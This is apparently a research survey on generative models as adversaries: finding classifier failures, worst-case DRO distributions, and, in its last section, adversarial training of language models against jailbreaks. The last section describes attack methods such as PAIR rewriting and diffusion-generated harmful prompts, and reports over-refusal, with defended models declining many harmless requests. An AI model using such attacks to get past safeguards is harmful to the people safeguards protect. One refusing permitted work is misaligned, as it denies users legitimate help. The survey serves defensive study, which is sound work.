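1. Collect real failures from data that the generator was not trained on.
2. Invert each one several times and keep the closest reconstruction.
3. Ask people whether the reconstruction still shows the same thing, without telling them the classifier's answer.
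4. Run the classifier on the reconstruction and count the cases in which it makes the same mistake.

Suppose a generator reconstructs 200 real failures of a classifier. People accept 150 of the reconstructions, and the classifier makes the same mistake on 90 of those. The generator has then reproduced 45% of the failures, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The 50 rejected reconstructions lost something visible. The other 60 looked right but no longer caused the mistake, perhaps because it depended on fine detail.

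Two comparisons would help interpret the result. Inverting generated images that fool the classifier shows how often inversion itself removes a failure. If 10% of those failures disappear, the generator may be able to produce about half of the real failures rather than 45%. Inverting real images that the classifier gets right shows how often reconstruction creates new mistakes, which could account for some of the 90.

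Earlier studies have carried out parts of this test. Bau and colleagues inverted photographs but did not run a classifier on the reconstructions. Buzhinsky and colleagues ran classifiers on reconstructions but compared overall accuracy rather than following individual failures. It is unclear whether anyone has carried out the full test.

Overall accuracy can hide how many of a classifier's original mistakes reconstruction corrects. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong. If reconstruction corrects 30 of those and causes 35 new mistakes, accuracy falls from 95% to 94.5%, even though 60% of the original mistakes have been corrected.

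The recall metric marks each real image as covered or not, so it can serve as a preliminary check that takes less work. If the spheres around generated images contain 60% of all real images but only 20% of those the classifier gets wrong, the generator probably omits many of the failures. The check can't show that the classifier would also get a nearby generated image wrong.

### How many real inputs does a test need?

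A test on real data can miss a rare mode for the same reason that random runs could miss the wall in the planning experiment: the sample may contain no example of it. A mode that makes up 0.1% of the data is absent from 1,000 independent inputs with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Even if the mode is present, the test reveals a problem only if the classifier fails on one of the examples. The last column assumes that it fails on 30% of them:

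| Real inputs | Chance of no example | Chance of no failure from the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

It takes more than one failure to notice a pattern, because a single mistake looks like any other. Rare modes can also matter as a group. If 100 modes each make up 0.1% of the data, together they make up 10% of it, and a test of 1,000 inputs will miss about 37 of them.

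Large benchmarks have the same problem within classes. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs per class, so a mode that makes up 1% of a class has about a 60% chance of being absent from the set.

Coverage metrics need even larger samples because they have to detect a small change in an average. With 50,000 images, the score of Salvy and colleagues has a standard deviation of just under 0.01, but losing a 0.1% mode would lower it by only about 0.001. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the sample would need to be about 400 times as large, or 20 million images, for that drop to equal two standard deviations.

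A rare group is much easier to test if someone already knows about it. Testing the classifier on a few hundred sevens with crossbars would give a good estimate of its error rate on them, but would not measure its errors on groups that nobody has thought of.

### Choosing a generator with wider coverage

Generators trained on likelihood should leave fewer gaps, because their objective penalizes omissions. In the tests by Ravuri and Vinyals, images from VQ-VAE-2 gave an accuracy of 54.83%, 12 points more than BigGAN-deep's, and no class had zero accuracy. VQ-VAE-2's FID was much worse, 38.05 compared with 11.78, but the results for reconstructions show that FID exaggerates such differences. But likelihood training alone is not enough. On CIFAR-10, a generator trained on exact likelihood gave 64.02%, less than the 71.87% and 76.35% of two GANs.

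*Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists precision and recall for several ImageNet generators, including its own:

| Generator | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Flow, similar to diffusion | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Drifting Model, latent L/2 | One-step, not a GAN | 0.79 | 0.62 |

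Small differences in recall mean little because of the metric's weaknesses, but the newer generators have about twice the recall of BigGAN-deep and lose only 4 to 9 points of precision. StyleGAN-XL is a GAN, like BigGAN-deep, so the improvement doesn't depend only on the type of generator. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) also reports strong precision and recall for a generator trained by matching real and generated images to their nearest neighbours.

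Diffusion models can still lose very rare modes. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* derives a limit for a mixture of two modes:

(error in a mode's share)² ≤ training loss / sensitivity.

Here the loss measures the remaining error in the model's gradients, averaged over noise levels. The sensitivity is high if training includes noise levels at which the modes overlap, and a badly chosen noise schedule can reduce it. If the loss is 0.0001 and the sensitivity is 1, a mode's share can be wrong by up to one percentage point. This is a useful guarantee for a mode that makes up 20% of the data, but a mode that makes up 0.1% could disappear entirely.

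The user of a conditional generator chooses which class to generate, so no class has to be left out, but the images of a class can still be poor or lack variety. The CIFAR-10 GAN that produced only about 2,500 distinct cars was conditional, as is BigGAN-deep. Requesting narrower groups, such as sevens with a crossbar, would help only if the training data had labels for them.

### Searching more of the latent space

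Relaxing the limits on the code widens the search without retraining the generator. Ravuri and Vinyals generated training images from BigGAN-deep with different limits, redrawing any number in the code that fell outside them. The Inception Score is a rough measure of quality that rises when a standard classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes:

| Range of each number | Accuracy on real photographs (%) | Inception Score | FID |
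|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 5.11 | 339 | 20.75 |
| −1 to 1 | 15.66 | 316 | 14.37 |
| −2 to 2 | 39.07 | 214 | 7.42 |
| −3 to 3 | 42.65 | 109 | 11.78 |
| −4 to 4 | 40.98 | 49 | 28.67 |

Accuracy rose as the range widened to 3, which suggests that the added images contained useful variety. At 4, the harm from flawed images apparently outweighed any further gain. Stutz and colleagues used a limit of 2, which gave the best FID here but not the best accuracy. Their generators were different, so the best limit may differ too. The Inception Score fell by half between 2 and 3, so a wider search would need more human checking.

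### Adding generators, rare data or pixel noise

Searching several generators covers at least as much as searching any one of them, but it gains nothing if they all have the same gaps. Suppose each of three generators has a 50% chance of omitting a certain mode. If the omissions are independent, all three omit it 12.5% of the time, but if they have a common cause, the figure could be as high as 50%. Arora and Zhang tested a mixture of three GANs trained together and found duplicates at about the same sample size as with a single GAN. Combining different types of generator might work better. However, a search over several generators can exploit the flaws of every one of them, which can make the results less realistic.

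Oversampling shows the generator rare training images more often. It should help if training would otherwise end before the generator had learned them, as the experiments on learning times suggest. But 50 sevens with a crossbar, shown 20 times each, are still 50 different images, and the generator may learn to copy them. New real images are probably more useful. ImageNet has separate classes for almost a hundred dog breeds, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN combined fairly high recall with high precision on dogs. They think the extra training data improved the image quality.

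Adding small pixel noise to each generated image lets the search reach images outside the generator's range. If every real image lies within a covering radius η of that range, noise of length η can in principle reach them all. In practice, small noise can restore missing texture but not a missing mode. For example, the limit of 0.3 per pixel that Song and colleagues used for digits allows at most a faint grey crossbar, not a black one. Most of the inputs that noise adds are also unrealistic. Noise can improve a generator's likelihood score without improving the search, because it gives every image some probability, including those in the missing mode.

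### Testing on real hard cases

Real inputs that classifiers often misclassify provide a realistic test that doesn't depend on a generator. However, people have to find and label these inputs, and a collection built around the mistakes of older classifiers may miss the weaknesses of newer ones. The collection also contains only failures that have already occurred, whereas a latent search can find new ones.

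Real hard cases can also improve the search, which can start from those that inversion preserves. The others indicate what kinds of image to add to the generator's training data, as long as some of each kind are held out to check whether the generator now covers them.

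## Can a generative model supply worst-case distributions instead of single inputs?

A latent search looks for individual inputs that make a model fail. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) looks for a whole distribution of inputs on which the model's average loss is high, and trains the model on it. Several methods use a generator to produce this distribution, and in small experiments they have reduced errors on data that differ from the training data. But these methods don't ensure that the distribution is realistic or includes kinds of data missing from the training set.

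### The worst distribution in a set

With x drawn from P, DRO solves

min over w of max over P ∈ B(P₀) of E[f(w, x)].

Here w is the model's parameters, f is its loss, P₀ is the observed distribution, and B(P₀) is an uncertainty set of distributions around P₀. The adversary can change how common each kind of input is, as well as the inputs themselves.

In the earlier example of a rare mode that makes up 2% of the data, the trained classifier failed on 30% of the rare images and 0.2% of the others. An adversary that raises the mode's share to 20% increases the overall failure rate from 0.8% to 6.2% without altering any images. Training on the new distribution gives the rare mode ten times its usual weight.

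The uncertainty set has to limit such changes, for example by bounding the KL divergence D(P‖P₀). Raising the mode's share from 2% to 20% gives a divergence of 0.30 nats. But a bound in this direction rules out any mode missing from the observed data. When P₀ is the training set itself, the adversary can only reweight training examples.

The Wasserstein distance has no such restriction. It is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) gives the example of objects whose lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. The Wasserstein distance is 1 to objects of 1 to 2 metres and 2 to objects of 2 to 3 metres, while the KL divergence is infinite in both cases.

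Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, describe the choice between KL-type and Wasserstein ambiguity sets as a dilemma. KL-type sets can have simple solutions but exclude data outside the observed support. Wasserstein sets include such data but require a search over infinitely many distributions. Exact methods for simplifying this search require convex losses, which deep networks rarely have. Approximate methods admit unrealistic distributions, and training on those can make a model too cautious on ordinary data.

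### Earlier uses of a generator

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treated training as a game between a classifier and a language model. The language model is the adversary, and it shifts probability toward labelled sentences that the classifier gets wrong. Because a poor adversary might generate nonsense, the classifier trains only on real sentences, each weighted by

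q(x, y) / q₀(x, y).

Here q is the adversary's probability for the sentence x with label y, and q₀ is the probability under a language model fitted to the ordinary data.

Michel and colleagues tested the method on film reviews. They added "so," to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones, which tempts a classifier to rely on that word. They then measured accuracy in each of the four combinations of label and prefix. These are the results in percent:

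| Training | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2 | 95.1 |
| KL set without a generator | 28.1 | 92.5 |
| Generative adversary | 35.0 | 84.2 |
| DRO with known groups | 67.7 | 77.9 |

The generative adversary raised worst-group accuracy considerably, but only about half as much as knowing the groups did. Its advantage over the KL set without a generator is uncertain, because its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.4 points over five runs. All four groups were present in the training data, so the test did not measure performance on groups missing from that data.

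Ren and Majumdar used a Wasserstein set to train robots. They wanted the set to be realistic and also broad in the features that matter for the task. A robot that grasps objects needs practice with varied shapes, for example, but not varied colours. They measured distances between the codes of an autoencoder and trained a small network to predict the robot's cost C from a code, because their simulator provided no gradient. They then replaced the limit on the Wasserstein distance with a penalty, which turns the adversary's problem into

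average over training codes z₀ of max over z of [C(z) − λ‖z − z₀‖].

Each training example gets its own latent search, and the worst-case distribution is just the collection of inputs that these searches find, such as mugs with narrower openings.

Other methods learn how individual inputs can vary. Wong and Kolter defined the uncertainty set around an image x as

{ g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

where g is the decoder of a VAE trained on pairs of original and altered images. Besides checking whether the set contains a close match to a held-out altered image, they measured how close its typical members are. For corrupted photographs, the error was 0.005 for the closest match and 0.029 on average. For changes in lighting, the figures were 0.006 and 0.049. The sets therefore contained good matches that a random draw would often miss.

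*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) also trains classifiers on the outputs of a learned model, G(x, δ), in which δ controls a natural variation of the image x. Its experiments include changes in the brightness and contrast of house numbers, and snow and haze in pictures of traffic signs.

### How GAS-DRO works

Wen and Yang let the adversary change the generator's parameters θ. Their method, GAS-DRO, solves

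min over w of max over θ of E[f(w, x)], subject to J(θ) ≤ ε,

where x now comes from the generator's distribution P_θ. For a diffusion model, J is the error in predicting the noise added to real data. For a VAE, it is the error in reconstructing real data. The method works as follows:

1. Train the generator on real data and keep a copy as a reference.
2. Generate samples with the reference and calculate the model's loss on each one.
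3. Adjust θ to make the high-loss samples more probable, while subtracting μJ(θ) from the adversary's objective.
4. Raise the weight μ if J exceeds ε, and lower it otherwise. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
5. Generate a new dataset with the adjusted generator, train the model on it, and return to step 2.

Step 3 uses proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method. It compares each sample's probability under the adjusted generator with its probability under the reference, and stops rewarding increases beyond a set ratio.

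Wen and Yang prove that the search approaches the worst distribution in the set, assuming that step 3 finds the best possible θ for the current μ. Gradient training can't guarantee this for a neural network.

### What the cap on J leaves open

The cap works because J helps to bound a KL divergence:

D(P₀‖P_θ) ≤ J(θ) + R + C.

R is the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the codes or final noise produced from real data. C is a constant that doesn't depend on θ. This direction penalizes omissions, so the adversary can add new data but can't completely drop the old data.

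However, the bound doesn't require the new data to be realistic. Suppose that a share s of the generator's outputs comes from some distribution Q and the rest from the real distribution. Whatever Q is, the divergence is at most

−log(1 − s).

For s = 10%, that is 0.11 nats, and for s = 50% it is 0.69 nats. A bound of 0.69 nats would allow half of the outputs to be random noise, yet it averages only about 0.0002 nats per value over the 3,072 values in a small colour image.

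Wen and Yang say the cap keeps the adversary's distributions consistent with the real one, but the bound shows only that those distributions still include the real data. Any realism in the added data must come from the generator's design, its original training and the limited size of its updates.

The bound also doesn't show how large the divergence is for a given ε, because C depends on the entropy of the real data, which is usually unknown. In practice, users have to choose ε by trial and error.

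### Results on shifted data

Wen and Yang tested GAS-DRO on forecasts of the carbon emissions per unit of electricity. They trained a small network on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, then tested it on 14 datasets from other years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives mean squared errors:

| Training | Average error | Highest error on any dataset |
|---|---|---|
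| GAS-DRO, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |
| GAS-DRO, VAE | 0.0168 | 0.0463 |
| Ren and Majumdar | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| Michel and colleagues | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Ordinary training with added diffusion samples | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| KL set | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Wasserstein set | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Ordinary | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |

With the diffusion model, GAS-DRO had the lowest error of the compared methods on all 14 datasets. But adding ordinary diffusion samples to the training data achieved 62% of its average improvement, and the search for a worst distribution accounts for the remaining 38%.

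The VAE version did almost as well on average and better on the hardest dataset. It took 494 seconds to train, compared with 1,897 for the diffusion version and 143 for ordinary training.

The best average result came at ε = 0.015. With a smaller cap, the generated data stayed too close to the training data, and with a larger one, the network learned to handle irrelevant distributions. The best value would be hard to find without data from the new region.

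*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method that used only diffusion models. It reports the same errors on the electricity data, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

Wen and Yang also trained a very small classifier on 4,096 handwritten digits from MNIST. They tested it on MNIST and on digits collected by the US Postal Service, both with and without added noise or missing patches. GAS-DRO's average accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 68.3% for Ren and Majumdar's method and 62.0% for ordinary training. Both generative methods used the same VAE, so a better generator doesn't explain the difference. GAS-DRO made its training images here by slightly changing the codes of real digits and decoding them with the adjusted decoder, so it explored variations of known digits more than entirely new kinds.

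### Planning computing capacity

Some forecasting errors harm decisions more than others. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) applies the diffusion method to a service that must reserve computing capacity for language models before the number of requests is known. The adversary searches for workloads that lead to poor decisions, rather than just inaccurate forecasts.

Wen and colleagues trained the forecaster on records of chatbot use from 2023 and tested it on seven datasets, including coding requests and records from 2024. They measured regret, the share of the best achievable net benefit that a method loses. Average regret was 16.4% with their method, 26.1% with a KL set, 33.5% with a Wasserstein set and 36.3% without DRO.

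The extra generated data may have produced this gain mainly by improving the forecaster in general, rather than by making it robust to changed workloads. On test data from the same source as the training data, the method reduced regret from 13.0% to 5.2%, a 60% reduction, compared with an average of 55% over all seven datasets. The comparison includes training data with added noise but not ordinary diffusion samples, which had produced most of the gain in the electricity forecasts.

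### A less favourable test

*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) tested GAS-DRO on a different problem, in which a shop has to order stock before it knows the demand, and both unsold goods and missed sales cost money. In a synthetic version, some situations were rare and could bring unusual demand. In those situations, GAS-DRO reduced the extra cost, compared with knowing the demand distribution perfectly, from 22.6 to 15.9.

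On real retail data for 20 products, GAS-DRO had the highest cost of the five methods tested:

| Method | Average cost | Stockouts (%) | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DRO | 1,230 | 10.9 | 64.6 |
| KL set | 1,459 | 10.7 | 71.3 |
| Wasserstein set | 1,213 | 9.4 | 66.4 |
| GAS-DRO | 1,712 | 1.9 | 86.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,203 | 8.4 | 67.1 |

GAS-DRO almost eliminated stockouts by ordering far too much, which is the excessive caution it was meant to avoid. The cause may be a poorly chosen cap, since Zhang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method. Still, the result shows that limiting J doesn't reliably prevent excessive caution.

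Zhang and colleagues also object that J is an average over the training data, while a shop has to decide for one particular day. An average error of 0.015 over 1,000 days could come from an error of 15 on one day and none on the others. They instead limit the Sinkhorn divergence between samples from the original and adversarial generators for that particular day. This divergence is a smoothed form of the squared Wasserstein distance that can be estimated from samples alone.

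Another test of this method used a robot that had to avoid pedestrians and a GAN that predicts where people will walk. With this method, the robot collided with someone in 11 of 200 tasks, compared with 22 without DRO and 14 with a KL set. With an ordinary Wasserstein set, it had 34 collisions and reached its goal only 142 times, apparently because the adversary produced walking paths that the GAN would not have generated. This supports using a generator to keep the adversary realistic, although the difference between 11 and 14 collisions is small.

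### Kinds of data that the training set lacks

Suppose that no seven in the training data has a crossbar. The cap in GAS-DRO allows the generator to produce sevens with crossbars but does not require it to. The adversary could add them in theory, but in practice step 3 learns only from the reference generator's samples. If crossbars appear in one output in a million, 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance of containing one.

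Even a kind of data that the generator already produces may not become much more common. In the electricity experiments, the reward stopped once a sample was 1.4 times as probable as under the generator trained on the original data. By itself, this reward would raise a 2% mode to 2.8%, although changes to shared parameters could raise it further. Wen and Yang also adjusted only the last 15 of the diffusion model's 500 steps, by which point most of a sample's overall form is probably already fixed.

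Their theory measures gaps in the generator with a number Γ, such that for every possible test distribution, some setting of θ produces a distribution within Wasserstein distance Γ of it. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in the data, these gaps add at most LΓ to the error in the estimated worst loss. But this result assumes that the cap allows the required setting of θ, and it gives no way to calculate Γ for unobserved distributions.

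A Sinkhorn or Wasserstein limit creates a different problem when data is missing. With squared distances, moving 1% of the probability a distance of 10 uses as much of the budget as moving all of it a distance of 1. A set wide enough to reach a small, distant group therefore also allows substantial changes to the rest of the distribution.

The electricity tests included regions that were absent from training, and GAS-DRO reduced the error in all of them. Its error for Queensland in 2023 was still 0.0509, more than ten times the 0.0047 for California in 2022. Some of that difference may reflect how hard each region is to forecast.

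A more direct approach is to learn the missing variation from other data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* includes tests that reuse learned models of variation on new datasets. For example, a model of snow learned from one collection of traffic signs could add snow to another that has none. The same approach could add crossbars to sevens, if someone knew they were missing and had examples to learn from.

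## Does the approach carry over to language models?

Developers can train language models for safety on generated prompts, much as they train image classifiers on generated images. The main example, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), made two models much harder to misuse. But most of its advantage over earlier defences appeared on test prompts from the same kind of generator that produced its training prompts.

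### What changes with text

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which an attacker can only swap, add or remove whole. A small distance between two texts also doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning by changing one token, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if every token changes.

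The goal also differs, because a classifier should keep its answer when an input changes slightly, while a language model should respond safely to every harmful request, which it can do in many ways. If a rewritten prompt no longer asks for anything harmful, a helpful answer to it isn't a failure, just as a classifier is right to change its answer when a 5 has become a 6. Refusing harmless requests is also a mistake, but a test made up only of attacks wouldn't reveal it, and a model that refused everything would pass.

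Searching for the worst text is slow because tokens can't be changed gradually by following a gradient. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* instead searches over embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model first converts tokens into. This is orders of magnitude faster, but the altered embeddings usually match no actual text, much as a pixel attack usually leaves the data manifold. *MixAT* adds attacks on real text to the training because changes to embeddings miss some of the weaknesses that those attacks exploit.

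### Prompts that training never covers

Hu and colleagues, who introduced DAT in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish two reasons why adversarial training can fail. The search may miss the worst small change to a training prompt, or the training prompts may cover too few of the ways people phrase requests. A stronger search near the same prompts solves only the first problem. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods neglected the second, which left models vulnerable to simple rewording and translation.

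To get more prompts, they use a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, so they learn which responses are likely to follow a prompt. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, which learns to fill gaps anywhere in a text. During training, it predicts a random share of hidden tokens from the tokens that remain on either side. To generate text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

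LLaDA approximates the joint distribution of prompts and responses, so it can generate plausible prompts for a given response. Like the training objectives of many image generators, its loss penalizes leaving out kinds of text found in the training data, but only weakly pushes the model to produce rare kinds as often as they occur.

### The combined objective

Let y be a harmful response, x a prompt that could lead to it, and δ a change to the prompt's embeddings. The main part of DAT's objective is

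min over θ of E_y E_{x ∼ p_diff(x | y)} [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where p_diff is the diffusion model's distribution and θ is the parameters of the language model under training. The loss L falls as that model becomes less likely to produce y and more likely to refuse. Training also includes harmless requests, on which a second term keeps the model's answers close to the original ones.

The uncertainty set for each response contains the prompts that the generator can produce and the embedding changes around them. DAT treats these two parts differently. It averages over generated prompts and searches for the worst case only among embedding changes:

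1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the diffusion model generates 1,000 prompts.
2. DAT keeps the 16 prompts that make the harmful response most likely, which gives 1,600 training prompts.
3. During training, a search of 20 or 40 gradient steps changes each prompt's embeddings to raise the loss.
4. The language model's weights change to lower the loss on the results.

### Results on two models

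Hu and colleagues tested DAT on two open-weight models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They compared it with MixAT, continuous adversarial training (CAT), which searches only over embeddings, and two defences that act on a model's internal signals, latent adversarial training (LAT) and circuit breakers. An automated judge classified each answer as harmful or not.

In the table, "any attack" is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of five attacks succeeded. The last column is the share of harmless prompts answered in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. All figures are percentages:

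| Model and training | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no defence | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts without embedding search | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no defence | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
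| CAT | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT had by far the lowest success rate for any attack on both models. Models trained with DAT answered far fewer harmless prompts than the undefended models, though about as many as models with most rival defences. Models with circuit breakers answered more, but their training data included XSTest. DAT barely changed Llama3-8B's scores on general knowledge and science questions, but lowered Qwen2.5-14B's by 1.6 to 4.6 points.

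Most of DAT's lead comes from the diffusion-generated prompts. The separate success rates of the other four attacks imply that at least one of them worked on 5% to 8% of requests for Qwen2.5-14B with DAT and on 5% to 7% with MixAT. For Llama3-8B, the ranges are 8% to 18% with DAT and 4% to 10% with MixAT. DAT was therefore no better than MixAT on these four attacks. As with images, a test that uses the same generator as training can't measure robustness to inputs that the generator doesn't produce.

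Both parts of the objective mattered. Training on diffusion prompts without the embedding search worked well against similar prompts, but an attack that made random changes to the text still succeeded on 88% of requests. This matches the results for images, where training on generated inputs gave little protection against norm-bounded attacks.

Using more prompts for each behaviour also lowered the success rate of diffusion-generated prompts against Llama3-8B, from 54% with one prompt to 22% with 16. The rate in the main results was higher, at 32% with 16 prompts, perhaps because the models in this experiment answered fewer harmless requests (about 40%).

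### A guarantee about the average

Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that comes from using generated prompts. Let R_pop be the average worst-case loss over real prompts that lead to harmful responses, and R_diff the same average over generated prompts. Suppose that the loss always lies between −M and M. Suppose also that the total variation distance between real and generated prompts, averaged over harmful responses, is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. Then

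|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε.

The proof uses the fact that the averages of a function with values between −M and M under two distributions differ by at most 2M times the total variation distance between the distributions. Applying this to each response and averaging gives the result. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the two averages differ by at most 0.1.

A model can fail completely on a rare kind of prompt even when the difference between averages is small. Suppose one kind makes up 1% of real prompts, and the generator omits it but is otherwise perfect. The total variation distance is then 0.01, so with M = 1 the bound is only 0.02. The trained model could still fail on every prompt of the missing kind, and an attacker who discovers this can use only those prompts and succeed every time.

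The bound is also hard to use in practice because nobody knows the true distribution of prompts, so nobody can calculate ε.

Rare failures are hard to find by testing too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical test contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may process billions a day. Their method forecasts rare failures from small tests, but it assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it can't forecast failures on a kind of prompt that the test distribution leaves out.

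Another response is to give difficult examples more weight in training. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) apply the KL form of distributionally robust optimization to prompts, weighting each in proportion to exp(L/τ), where L is its loss. With τ = 1, a prompt with a loss of 3 among 15 with a loss of 1 gets 33% of the weight instead of 6%. For one training method on Mistral-7B, this weighting reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%. But like other methods based on KL sets, it can't add a kind of prompt that is missing from the training data. In one case it also led to over-refusal, when a version of Llama-3-8B resisted every attack but scored only 65% on simple harmless queries.

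### What the filter discards

DAT's filter keeps the most effective 1.6% of the generated prompts, but the theorem applies to unfiltered prompts from the generator. Even if the generator were perfect, the total variation distance between its full output and the top 1.6% would be 0.984. The bound would then be 1.97M, barely below the largest possible difference of 2M, so it guarantees almost nothing about training on the filtered prompts.

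But the filter clearly helped in Hu and colleagues' tests. They trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, adjusting for how many harmless requests each answered. The first resisted 78% of attacks with diffusion-generated prompts, and the second resisted 39%. A model trained on just one effective prompt for each behaviour resisted 46%. Training on prompts that don't make even an undefended model fail apparently helps little. The comparison doesn't include 16 prompts chosen at random, or 16 chosen to be as varied as possible, so it doesn't show whether keeping only the most effective prompts is the best choice.

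Suppose a certain kind of prompt makes up 2% of the generator's output. The 100,000 generated prompts would include about 2,000 of that kind, and a random sample of 1,600 would include about 32. If 16 other prompts always score higher, the filter keeps none of that kind, so training misses it even though the generator produces it. Grouping similar prompts and keeping the best of each group would reduce the problem.

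A prompt's rank can also change during training. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) collected new attacks after each round of training. Diffusion-generated prompts made up 33% of the successful attacks on the original Qwen2.5-14B and 77% after the first round. Scoring prompts only once, against the original model, can therefore discard some that would have been useful later.

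### An independent test of DAT

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested the released DAT models and found more failures than Hu and colleagues had reported. At least one attack succeeded on 44% of requests for Qwen2.5-14B, up from the reported 18%, and on 47% for Llama3-8B, up from 36%. The increase came mainly from PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Its success rate rose from 0% to 35% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 8% to 38% for Llama3-8B. Their version of PAIR was stronger in general, since it also succeeded more often against the undefended models and the other defences. Diffusion-generated prompts succeeded slightly less often than reported on Qwen2.5-14B and about half as often on Llama3-8B, so DAT resisted these prompts at least as well as reported.

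The test also showed that DAT left little variety in the model's answers, even though the training prompts were varied. Of 100,000 answers that DAT's version of Qwen2.5-14B gave to harmful requests, 99.66% were identical refusals. Other kinds of refusal had become less likely than before training.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues' own method trains a model that receives an altered request to match the word probabilities it would have had for the original one. They tested all the defences in the same way, again with results in percent:

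| Model and training | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no defence | 100 | 84.0 |
| DAT | 44 | 50.0 |
| Self-distillation | 14 | 31.2 |
| DAT, then self-distillation | 1 | 35.2 |
| Llama3-8B, no defence | 100 | 80.0 |
| DAT | 47 | 42.4 |
| Self-distillation | 8 | 44.0 |

On Qwen2.5-14B, self-distillation's advantage may come partly from refusing more often. That can't explain the result on Llama3-8B, where self-distillation answered slightly more harmless prompts than DAT did. But 8% is the lowest rate measured on the test requests across several training rounds, and the rate rose to 14% and 16% in later rounds.

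Akhondzadeh and colleagues left harmless requests out of one round of training for Llama3-8B. Attacks then succeeded on only 1% of requests, but the model answered none of the harmless XSTest prompts.

### Generators that learn from the model's failures

DAT's generator stays fixed while the language model trains. Several defences, including *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) and *MAGIC* (2026), instead train the generator and the defended model together. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a single model alternates between writing difficult prompts and answering them safely. These generators are closer to a latent search than DAT's is, because they are trained to find failures rather than to imitate a distribution. That objective doesn't require them to cover every kind of prompt.

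In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of the prompts matters. Their generator is trained by reinforcement learning, without examples of known attacks, and earns no reward if the model's answer is unrelated to the original request. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the generator's prompts and tested it on five other families of attack. The average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%. The same training procedure with prompts from PAIR gave a reduction of 28.6%, even though PAIR was one of the five families in the test. The wider range of prompts therefore seems to have helped.

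The defended model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44.4% of the XSTest prompts. It answered 96% of those about public figures but only 8% of those set in games or fiction, apparently because many of the generated training prompts had fictional settings. Its score on a general test of conversation also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50.

Results on translated requests were mixed. On one benchmark, the model refused 92% of them before training and 77% after, and the harm score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. On the other, the harm score fell slightly, from 0.091 to 0.079. Markasserithodi and colleagues think the score rose on the first benchmark because training slightly weakened the model's safety in other languages. Another possible cause is that the generator wrote few or no prompts in the languages tested, which included Zulu and Guarani.
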